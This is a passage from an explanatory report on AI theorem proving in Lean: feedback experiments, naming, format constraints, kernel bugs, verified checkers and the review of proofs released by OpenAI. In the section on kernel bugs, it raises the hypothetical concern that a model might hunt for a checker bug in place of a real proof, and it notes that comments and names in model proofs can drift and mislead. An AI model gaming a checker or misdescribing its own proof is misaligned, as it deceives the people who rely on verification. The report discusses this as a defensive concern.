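If the model sees Lean's response and continues from there, the response becomes part of the reasoning. For example, the error from `omega` after the wrong witness `k + k` can give the model information it had not worked out itself, which fits the large gain that Requena and colleagues got from such feedback. Similarly, an accountant who sees in a spreadsheet that two totals disagree will reason differently, even if she doesn't yet know which entry is wrong.

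By this standard, models reason in Lean during goal-state search, where every step starts from a state that Lean has computed. They also do so in outline filling, because the outline's claims are Lean statements and all further work starts from them. In interleaving, they may reason in Lean, but this depends on whether the model uses the Lean fragments in its own text, and the comparisons so far do not show whether it does. In translation, Lean mainly serves as a test.

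The objection is therefore wrong as a general claim about provers, but most of the ideas in 2025 did come from prose. Adding prose to Lean helped in nearly every reliable comparison, and the largest gains came when a model could plan or find an answer in prose before starting the formal work. Models did best when they used prose to decide what to try and Lean to keep exact track of what followed from it.

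## Which features of Lean make it usable for models

Lean's designers gave it many features, and a model may need only some of them. Six could plausibly explain why models do well in it:

- *A sound automatic check.* The kernel rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust the author.
- *Feedback before the end.* Lean displays goal states, points to the step that failed and accepts outlines with gaps.
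- *Human-written text.* Models can learn from Mathlib and other Lean code.
- *Meaningful names.* A name such as `even_add_even` hints at what the theorem is about.
- *Compression.* One tactic or definition can stand for many small steps.
- *Room for new concepts.* Authors can define new objects without changing the rules of the language.

A feature is necessary if models fail without it, and helpful if they still work without it but are less accurate, slower or more expensive. Lean's success doesn't show which of the six features are necessary, because Lean has all of them. The evidence has to come from experiments that remove a feature or from other codes that lack it.

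### The same puzzles in four formal languages

*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) tested whether the choice of formal language makes a difference. A model translated a logic puzzle into a formal language, and a separate program, the solver, worked out the answer. A very simple puzzle would be "Each cat is a carnivore. Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is a carnivore."

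They compared four languages. Two were notations for first-order logic, the usual one and the one used by the Python library NLTK, and they gave both versions to the same solver. The other two, Answer Set Programming (ASP) and the Python tool Pyke, were logic programming languages, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules.

The puzzles came from three datasets. ProntoQA (500 test puzzles) is about fictional creatures, ProofWriter (600) consists of computer-generated rules and facts, and experts wrote part of FOLIO (204). The seven models ranged from about 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Beiser and colleagues tried eight prompt styles, and each prompt contained one worked example in the chosen language.

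On ProntoQA and ProofWriter, the average accuracy was 65.3% with first-order logic, 60.4% with NLTK, 53.9% with ASP and 45.8% with Pyke. The results varied a great deal by model:

| Model | First-order logic | Pyke | Best of the four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.9% | 59.8% | First-order logic |
| Ministral-8B | 75.9% | 39.9% | First-order logic |
| Llama-8B | 52.0% | 20.8% | NLTK |
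| DeepSeek-8B | 33.2% | 1.4% | First-order logic |
| DeepSeek-32B | 61.1% | 53.4% | ASP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5% | 68.2% | NLTK |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 77.3% | ASP |

Every model scored higher with first-order logic than with Pyke. The gap was more than 30 percentage points for three of the small models but only about eight for the three largest. The ranking of the other languages is less certain. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored a tenth of a point higher with first-order logic than with NLTK.

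Some errors came from particular design decisions. ASP has two kinds of negation, `-` for what is known to be false and `not` for what the program cannot prove. Models confused the two and wrote invalid expressions such as `-not p1(wren)`. In Pyke, models left out necessary line breaks.

The choice of language therefore matters, at least for smaller models, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. First-order logic and Pyke differ in notation, in what they can express and in how often they appear in training data. Beiser and colleagues suspect that training data explains the differences in results, but they did not test this. First-order logic and NLTK differ only in notation, so comparing them comes closest to isolating one feature, but the five-point gap between them is small compared with the variation between models and prompts. The models in this experiment also only had to state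 a problem, whereas models using Lean usually have to find the proof as well.

### A sound automatic check

A sound check lets developers train and use a model that usually fails, without an expert to grade every attempt. However, models can reason well in a code without such a check, so it isn't necessary for a code to be usable. The prose systems that scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad wrote their solutions in English, which no program can check with certainty.

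Strict proof checking can't fully explain Lean's success, because three other proof languages, Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath, also have strict checkers.

### Feedback before the end

Lean can give feedback on a proof before it is complete. Kim and Yun explain that it records the goals and any errors for each tactic, and that a program can look up this record at any point in the proof. Lean can also check proof outlines whose gaps are marked with `sorry`.

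The large gain that Requena and colleagues got from returning Lean's errors to the model leaves open how much the model learned from the errors themselves. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, investigated this with difficult miniF2F problems. For each problem they kept one failed proof and gave the model four new attempts, changing only what the prompt contained. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its thinking mode switched off, and the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The table gives the number of problems solved:

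| Contents of the prompt, besides the theorem | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| Request and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Request, notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Request, notice, the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Request, notice, the failed proof and another problem's error message | 26 | 16 |
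| Request, notice and the correct error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| Request, notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Each model did worse when the prompt included its own failed proof. One reason may be that the models copied it. Qwen repeated the failed proof word for word in 16.6% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. Both models did about as well with another theorem's failed proof in the prompt as with no proof.

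The correct error message made up for the harm for Qwen. A message from another problem helped much less, so Qwen was using the message's content. DeepSeek-Prover got no such benefit. For either model, no kind of feedback was clearly better than simply asking it to prove the theorem.

Longer runs gave similar results. With 64 attempts on each of 11 problems, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it saw its earlier proofs and their errors. Independent attempts would have succeeded 62.8% of the time. With so few problems, this difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's was much larger, at 24.5% against 75.3%. Repair also took more compute, since Qwen's average prompt grew from 115 tokens to about 9,100.

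These results don't contradict those of Requena and colleagues, whose models were larger, could think before answering, and had search tools and notes on earlier attempts. Qwen had to start writing its new proof immediately, without first working out what an error meant. Feedback therefore seems to help a model that can interpret it, but models can also prove theorems without it, through many independent attempts. Only goal-state search requires feedback, because the model gets its next goal from Lean.

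### Human-written text

Models learn to write a language mostly from examples, so they should do better in languages with a lot of text. The change from Lean 3 to Lean 4, the current version, provides some evidence. Mathlib moved to Lean 4 in 2023. The two versions look similar, but Lean 4 rejects much of the old syntax. Of the 167 failed Qwen proofs that Li and Li used, 50 were still in Lean 3.

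Most of the benefit of error messages came from the 50 problems with outdated proofs. Qwen solved 25 of these when given the proof and the error message, compared with 8 when given the proof alone. On the other 117 problems, adding the error message raised the number solved only from 10 to 15. The messages helped mainly by showing that the proof was written in the wrong version of the language.

Old text can therefore interfere with a new code that resembles it. Developers try to counter this in their instructions. The instructions for the prover in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) explicitly require Lean 4 syntax and forbid Lean 3. After a failed attempt, the prover also gets up to ten error messages and a list of names that do not exist.

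Models are also better at proving statements written in a familiar form. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 488 miniF2F problems into about 5,700 versions, for example by replacing *x*<sup>2</sup> + 4*x* + 4 with (*x* + 2)<sup>2</sup>, and proved in Lean that each version was equivalent to the original. With eight attempts per problem, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the original problems in the validation set, which developers use to tune their models, and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewritten versions. In the test set, its score fell only from 61.7% to 59.7%. The larger drop on the validation set suggests that the model's developers had partly fitted it to the exact wording of those problems.

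Rewriting a problem in an equivalent form that is closer to what a model has learned can also help the model solve it. Olejniczak and colleagues had a program generate equivalent versions of a problem, keep those that looked most familiar to the model, and divide the attempts among them and the original. With 64 attempts, this raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on a collection of modified inequalities from 37.3% to 45.5%. In some cases, the model had failed all 64 attempts at the original but solved a rewritten version in all 16 attempts.

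It is less clear how much human-written text a model needs. Current methods seem to need some to start reinforcement learning, but not a huge amount. NanoProof learned Lean from a modest number of human proofs, and AlphaProof trained mostly on proofs it had found itself. A sound checker can thus partly make up for a shortage of human text.

Researchers could test how much the amount of training text matters by training copies of one model on different amounts of Lean and testing them on the same theorems. Comparing models' scores in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle would not settle the question, because these languages also differ in their libraries and automatic tactics.

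### Meaningful names

Lean proofs depend on names more than proofs on paper do. Avigad illustrates this with a simple fact: if a prime *p* divides a positive number *n*, then *n* is at least 2. A textbook would state this without giving a reason. A proof in an older version of Lean reads

```lean
le_trans prime_p.two_le $ le_of_dvd pos_n p_div_n
```

This combines three library theorems. `two_le` states that a prime is at least 2, `le_of_dvd` states that a divisor of a positive number is no larger than that number, and `le_trans` derives 2 ≤ *n* from 2 ≤ *p* and *p* ≤ *n*. Avigad observes that most facts like these have no name in ordinary mathematics, so Lean users have to learn Lean's names or search for them.

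Mathlib's names usually describe what the theorems say, which lets people and models guess them. The guesses are often wrong. *MathAdv* (2026), an analysis of failed proofs, reports that models sometimes cite theorems that sound like Mathlib's but do not exist. However, because the names are descriptive, a wrong guess can still lead to the right one. When a proof uses an unknown name, the prover in *VERITAS* (2026) splits it into words and searches 176,873 Mathlib theorems and lemmas for similar names. In a trial run on ten theorems, the model used one of the suggested names after 23 of 32 such errors.

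*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tests what happens when the names lose their meaning. The test uses the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises in which players build up arithmetic from a few axioms. Its 68 theorems don't need Mathlib or powerful tactics, and everything a proof may cite fits in the prompt.

For the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, Li replaced characters in the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems with random ones. For example, the rule *a* + succ(*d*) = succ(*a* + *d*), in which succ means "the next number", might become *a* § wq3(*d*) = wq3(*a* § *d*). The structure stays the same, but the symbols no longer suggest addition. The probability of replacing a character was *λ*<sup>2.5</sup>, with *λ* ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so about 10% of the characters change at *λ* = 0.4 and all of them at *λ*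 = 1. Each model tried every theorem five times at each value of *λ*, writing a plan in English and a proof in Lean.

Li compared the six levels with a statistical test. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the names made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | Significant loss of accuracy | Significantly slower |
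|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | No | Yes |

The two general-purpose models lost accuracy, while the three that reason at length before answering had no significant loss. Li concludes that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on the meanings of the names, and that the other models could work from the logical structure alone. The second conclusion is weaker than the first, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, and with five runs per level the test could easily miss a moderate loss. GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 is not far from the threshold.

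All five models took longer with random names, which Li interprets as the extra time needed to reconstruct the missing meanings. Part of the delay may simply come from having more tokens to read and write, since a common word is often a single token and a random string usually takes several.

Partly garbled names sometimes hurt models' performance more than completely random ones. Li suggests that a half-recognizable name can mislead a model, while a meaningless one forces it to look at the definition.

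The results of this experiment don't show how models would cope with a completely unfamiliar language. Lean's tactics, such as `rw` for rewriting and `induction`, kept their names, and the models could still plan in English. The models might also have recognized ordinary arithmetic behind the strange symbols, although Li found no model that mentioned this.

Descriptive names can also help with stating a problem. In *Making LLMs Reason?*, an earlier study of formal languages for logic puzzles, Beiser and Penz (2025) argue that "Rains → WetStreet" gives a model more information than "p1 → p2". They cite research in which both people and models reasoned better about cats and mammals than about invented creatures with the same logical relations.

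Names made for people thus help models too, but reasoning models seem able to do without them when the prompt contains all the definitions. Mathlib's hundreds of thousands of theorems don't fit in a prompt, so a model usually has to remember or look up the ones it needs, and meaningful names make both easier.

### Tactics, definitions and the length of proofs

Avigad describes the basic rules of formal systems as too fine-grained for ordinary mathematics. A proof that used only these rules would be far too long to write by hand and harder for a model to find. With tactics, a ten-step proof with 20 plausible choices at each step has about 10<sup>13</sup> possible sequences. If each tactic replaces five small steps, the same proof without tactics has 50 steps and, with 20 choices at each, about 10<sup>65</sup> possible sequences.

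An early experiment suggests that Lean's tactics matter a great deal. When Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu introduced the miniF2F benchmark in 2021, they tested similar models in Lean and in Metamath, a language in which a proof spells out every step. With eight attempts per problem, the Lean model proved about 29% of the test problems and the Metamath model less than 2%. Metamath also has a sound checker and a large human-written library, so those features alone don't explain Lean's higher score. The most likely explanation is Lean's tactics for arithmetic and inequalities, although the models' training data also differed.

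The *de Bruijn factor*, the usual measure of how much longer formal proofs are, is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the corresponding proof in prose. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who designed Automath, an early proof language, in the late 1960s. He estimated that a formal text might be 10 or 20 times as long as a very careful ordinary one. But he reported that this factor stayed constant as a textbook advanced, and he thought good abbreviations could reduce it.

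In 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk measured the factor for texts in several proof languages and found values around four. He compressed the files before comparing them, so that long names and repeated phrases would count for less.

Individual proofs can be far from this average. The prose proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has about 120 characters, and the four Lean tactics have 60, about half as many, because `omega` does the arithmetic. Aleph Prover's proofs of Putnam problems average 924 lines, about 23 times the length of a prose solution if that solution takes a page of 40 lines. These proofs may be longer than necessary, because Aleph Prover only had to find valid ones.

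A model has to generate this extra text in every attempt. If a prose proof takes 1,000 tokens and the de Bruijn factor is four, a hundred attempts in Lean take 400,000 tokens, even though 99 of them may be useless. If the factor stays constant, a proof that is twice as long in prose takes twice as many tokens per attempt in Lean. If the factor grew with the difficulty of the subject, Lean would become impractical for the theorems where a reliable check is most valuable.

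Compression therefore looks necessary for advanced mathematics but not for every task, since models proved theorems in the Natural Number Game using only basic tactics. Compression also has a drawback. Liang and colleagues noticed that some provers relied on automatic tactics when the proof required an idea.

### New concepts under fixed rules

Mathematicians constantly introduce new concepts, so a code for mathematics needs a way to add them. A Lean definition such as `IsEven` gives a short name to an expression, which the kernel can unfold when needed. The author can then state and prove theorems about even numbers with the same rules of inference as before. A model that has learned these rules doesn't have to learn new ones for each subject.

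In their comparison of logic languages, Beiser and colleagues could not test ASP and Pyke on FOLIO because its puzzles use features of classical logic that are practically impossible to express in ordinary logic programming. More training would not have helped, because there was no correct translation for the model to learn.

Lean allows new definitions, but a model may not use them well. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes tests of a prover on theorems from seven Lean projects, with up to 16 rounds of refinement. In most projects, the prover failed more often when more Lean code preceded the theorem. In a project on Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about Fourier series, it failed on most theorems with more than 40,000 characters of preceding code. Longer code contains more irrelevant material, but it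 also tends to precede harder theorems, so these results don't show that the new definitions caused the failures.

A code for research in many fields must have room for new concepts, although a code for a fixed type of puzzle does not need it if its vocabulary covers all the puzzles.

### When a required format lowers accuracy

Lean is a very strict format, and several experiments with simpler formats, including JSON (which stores data in labelled fields), suggest that strictness can make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compares three ways to get an answer in such a format. In constrained decoding, a program blocks every token that would violate the format. Alternatively, the prompt can ask for the format, or the model can answer in ordinary language and then convert its answer.

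Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. When the prompt only asked for a format, without blocking any tokens, the average results on these tasks for six of the models were:

| Model | Accuracy with a free answer | Change with a required format, in percentage points |
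|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 |

All six models with publicly available parameters did worse on average, but three of the four commercial models did not. Most of the loss came from asking for a format. In one comparison of the open models, this request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and blocking invalid tokens lowered them by another 1.6.

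Letting the model reason freely first restored most of the lost accuracy. The same approach helped with writing tasks. Lee and colleagues had another model grade the texts, and Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 points when it wrote freely and then converted the text to LaTeX.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers an explanation for why a rigid format can lead small models to give wrong answers that are still validly formatted. A model may need to write down partial results, and the format forces these into fields that programmers designed for their software. A small model may also have to use much of its capacity to get the brackets and quotation marks right.

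Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend strict formats. They show mathematically that blocking invalid tokens can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning before it stay the same. Let *P* be the model's original probability of writing the correct answer, and let *Z*<sub>*t*</sub> be the total probability of all permitted tokens at step *t* on the way to it. Blocking the others and rescaling the rest gives the new probability

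*P* / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> × *Z*<sub>2</sub> × … × *Z*<sub>*T*</sub>).

No *Z*<sub>*t*</sub> is greater than 1, so the result is at least *P*. If the model would have written an invalid token 20% of the time at one step and never at the others, the probability of the correct answer rises by a quarter, for instance from 40% to 50%. This calculation assumes that the format permits the correct answer, and it does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues point out that those constraints can exclude good lines of thought as well as bad ones.

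In experiments with eleven models, ruling out invalid answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. In one task, joining the last letters of several names, Qwen3.5-9B reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer. Accuracy was 86.8% without constraints on the extracted answer and 89.9% with them. When Qwen3.5-9B had to reason inside a JSON field, accuracy was 77%, though it varied widely between prompts.

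The two studies differ on how much blocking tokens hurts performance, but both support letting a model reason freely before it has to use a strict format. The provers that plan in prose and finish in Lean fit this pattern. The comparison is limited because JSON only packages the reasoning, while a Lean goal state can give a model new information. Still, how well a model works in a strict code seems to depend partly on whether it is also allowed to use a freer one.

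### Languages designed for models

If human needs shaped Lean, a language designed for models might suit models better. Some designers have started by reducing the number of tokens a model has to process. Token-Oriented Object Notation (TOON), introduced in 2025, is a format for passing data to language models. It saves tokens by listing a table's column names once, whereas JSON repeats them in every row. However, TOON is a data format rather than a code for reasoning.

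Beiser and Penz come closer to a code for reasoning. They argue that a model need not write in the solver's input language, because an ordinary program can translate between that language and the model's. Designers could then adapt the model's language to its strengths and keep the solver. In the later study, Beiser and colleagues did this on a small scale by writing a program to convert ordinary first-order logic into the solver's notation. Models scored about five points higher on average than when they wrote the solver's notation themselves. The notation that helped was closer to the one in textbooks, so it was also more familiar to people.

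They plan to create new languages for this purpose and train small models on them. Yang and colleagues likewise propose that AI systems construct their own formal languages. In both cases, a new language would start with no text to learn from. Its designers could automatically translate existing Lean proofs into it and let the model practise with a checker, as provers already do. A fair test would compare two copies of a model given equal practice, one in Lean and one in the new language.

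A formal language for plans might be a more useful addition than a more compact notation for proofs. Avigad notes that mathematicians have formal languages for definitions, theorems and proofs, and asks why they have none for plans, such as reducing a problem to a simpler case and then proving that case. Models still make most of their plans in prose. With a formal language, a program could check that the parts of a plan fit together, as Lean already does for outlines with gaps, but someone would still have to judge whether the plan was likely to succeed.

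## What can be inspected in a machine-checked proof

A sound check lets mathematicians accept a proof from an author they have no reason to trust. But "the proof is checked in Lean" covers less than it seems to. Someone who receives a Lean proof from a model may want to inspect any of four things:

| Object | What the inspector wants to know | Who or what can inspect it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
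| Formal statement | Does it express the intended claim? | A person who knows both Lean and the subject | Reading the statement and the definitions behind it, from one line to many thousands |
| Validity | Does the theorem follow from the axioms? | The kernel | Computing time and memory |
| Argument | Why is the theorem true? | A person who can follow the proof | Reading time, which grows with the length of the proof |
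| Process | How did the model arrive at the proof? | Mainly the developer, who has the prompts, the logs and the model | Getting access to records, which may be incomplete |

The kernel's acceptance shows only that a proof is valid. A person still has to confirm that `IsEven` means "even" in the four-line proof about even numbers. The kernel also accepts the uninformative one-line proof. The text would be the same whether the model worked the proof out or reproduced it from a tutorial.

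### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to interpret such claims in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In it, he poses four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in Lean?

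Question 1 is about the formal statement, and the others are about validity. None of them concerns the argument or the process.

### Is the statement right?

A small change to a definition can turn an absurd-looking theorem into a true one. Here is the earlier definition of evenness with the 2 moved to the other side of the equation:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, 2 * n = k

theorem every_number_even (n : Nat) : IsEven n := by
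  exists 2 * n
```

A number *n* now counts as "even" if twice *n* equals some number *k*. That is true of every *n*, including 7, so the kernel is right to accept the theorem. The theorem looks absurd only because of the name `IsEven`, and that absurdity would alert a reader to the mistake. But the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even also holds under the altered definition, and it looks correct.

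A mistake that makes a theorem false is easier to notice than one that makes it too easy, because it shows up as a failure to prove the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard shows a Lean version that looks right but ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version compiles, but it is false because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so no valid proof of it can exist.

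A formal proof can provide evidence that a statement is right even when nobody has fully checked its definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. When Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it, the file with the statement imported more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions a reader needs to understand the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof by Axiom Math's system the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to include groups that don't belong could still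 go unnoticed.

How much work it takes to inspect a statement depends largely on the library. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because Mathlib lacked some of the concepts. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib and fits on one line, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Once people have reviewed a definition and added it to Mathlib, every later theorem can use it, so the work per theorem falls.

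### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

Compiling is routine for a small project but can be difficult for a large one. Buzzard's own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean project runs its author's programs, which could in theory delete files.

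Code that compiles may still leave gaps or prove something other than the intended theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In an editor, two blue check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof cites an earlier theorem that contains the placeholder `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, counting any missing proof as an axiom. For a complete proof, it should list at most three axioms, all standard in Lean. In a forum discussion, Rute (2025) says that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

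The strictest check uses a program called Comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in a trusted file, leaving out the proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it, then has one or more kernels check it again outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file and uses only permitted axioms. The manual recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This precaution is sensible even without any intent to deceive, because training rewards any output that passes.

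Comparator can't detect a mistake in the trusted file, however. If that file contained the altered definition of `IsEven`, `every_number_even` would pass.

### Kernel bugs and verified checkers

The kernel is also a program, and in 2026 people found several bugs in it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. The bug was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a bug report on 28 July.

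The usual protection against such bugs is to check a proof with a second kernel written by other people. This failed at first because the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, due to an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant part was ported from it. A second checker therefore adds much less protection if it is out of date or copies the first. However, when an OpenAI cybersecurity system helped find further mistakes in the official kernel, nanoda caught all of them.

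These discoveries made some people wonder whether a model might look for a bug instead of a proof. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026), because he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He and his colleagues encouraged other programmers to write more checkers, and a public comparison site now lists 36. But he thought the real remedy was a *verified* checker, one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

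Breitner supervised Anthropic's model Claude as it wrote such a checker, con-leche, and the proof. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means that one can interpret the definitions and theorems in any accepted file as true claims about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

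The proof about con-leche still assumes that the set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain a bug. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's compiler.

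In October 2026, Lean began shipping with the external checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all. The main limit now is size. De Moura reports that one project has more than 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. The current way of running external checkers does not scale to developments that large.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

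On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that claimed full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems. By Buzzard's count, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42% when counting main results instead of papers.

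A day later, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims and assumptions. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code.

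That fact alone is weak evidence for the value of Lean. All three withdrawals trace back to one error, and if that error was equally likely to occur in any of the papers, it had a 55% chance of occurring in one without Lean code. How the kernel works is better evidence. If a proof derives *x* = −*y* and then continues with *x* = *y*, the kernel rejects the next step, however plausible the surrounding text. The error also can't spread to other formal proofs, because they can cite a lemma only in the form that was proved.

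But a paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive.

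For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically worked through the four questions by mid-November. Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, and these need traditional review. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

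The check also doesn't show whether a result matters. Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him. Just one of them had been formally verified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that formalization can support a proof's logical consistency but cannot establish that the result is new or important.

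Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. This would have made the release more reliable without extra work, although readers would still have had to check the statements.

### What the rules leave free

Lean's rules determine which steps are valid. They leave the author free to choose the names, the comments, the order of the lemmas and the route to the result, and to include lemmas that the proof doesn't need. With the original definition of `IsEven`, this is a valid proof:

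```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  -- By symmetry, we may assume that a is at most b.
  have key : a * b = b * a := Nat.mul_comm a b
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exists k + m
  omega
```

The comment describes an assumption that does not appear in the proof. The claim called `key` is true, and the kernel checks it, but the proof works without it. The proof is valid, but a reader who trusted the comment and the name `key` would wrongly conclude that the theorem depends on the relative size of *a* and *b* and on the order of multiplication.

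A misleading name does more harm in a statement than in a proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. An author can also redefine the natural numbers or their operations, so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. Lean's manual advises readers who have doubts to examine every definition and any custom notation in a statement. Some external checkers can print the statement in a raw form that custom notation does not affect.

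A program can test whether a proof needs a lemma by deleting the lemma and compiling the proof again. Checking whether names are meaningful is harder, because a proof stays valid if someone consistently replaces every name with a random string, as Li did in the Obfuscated Natural Number Game. Only a reader can judge whether a comment is accurate.

This limits Lean's protection against drift. The kernel prevents a model from changing the meaning of `exists`, but training on accepted proofs does nothing to keep comments truthful or the names of new lemmas informative. Comments and names can drift as freely as an English chain of thought, and people rely on them most when trying to follow the argument.

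### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

The paper that accompanies a Lean proof, where readers usually look for the argument, may not describe the proof that Lean checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean proof. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

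If the argument in the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper, the kernel has checked only the Lean proof. A mathematician who studies the paper to find out why the result holds is then studying an argument that no program has checked. To rule out such a difference, someone who understands both texts has to compare them step by step.

Here too, the kernel can confirm that the proof is valid but not that its statement captures the original question. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says that community members checked the proof with verifiers they had built themselves, and it passed. The magazine notes that mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answered the original question.

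### How the model found the proof

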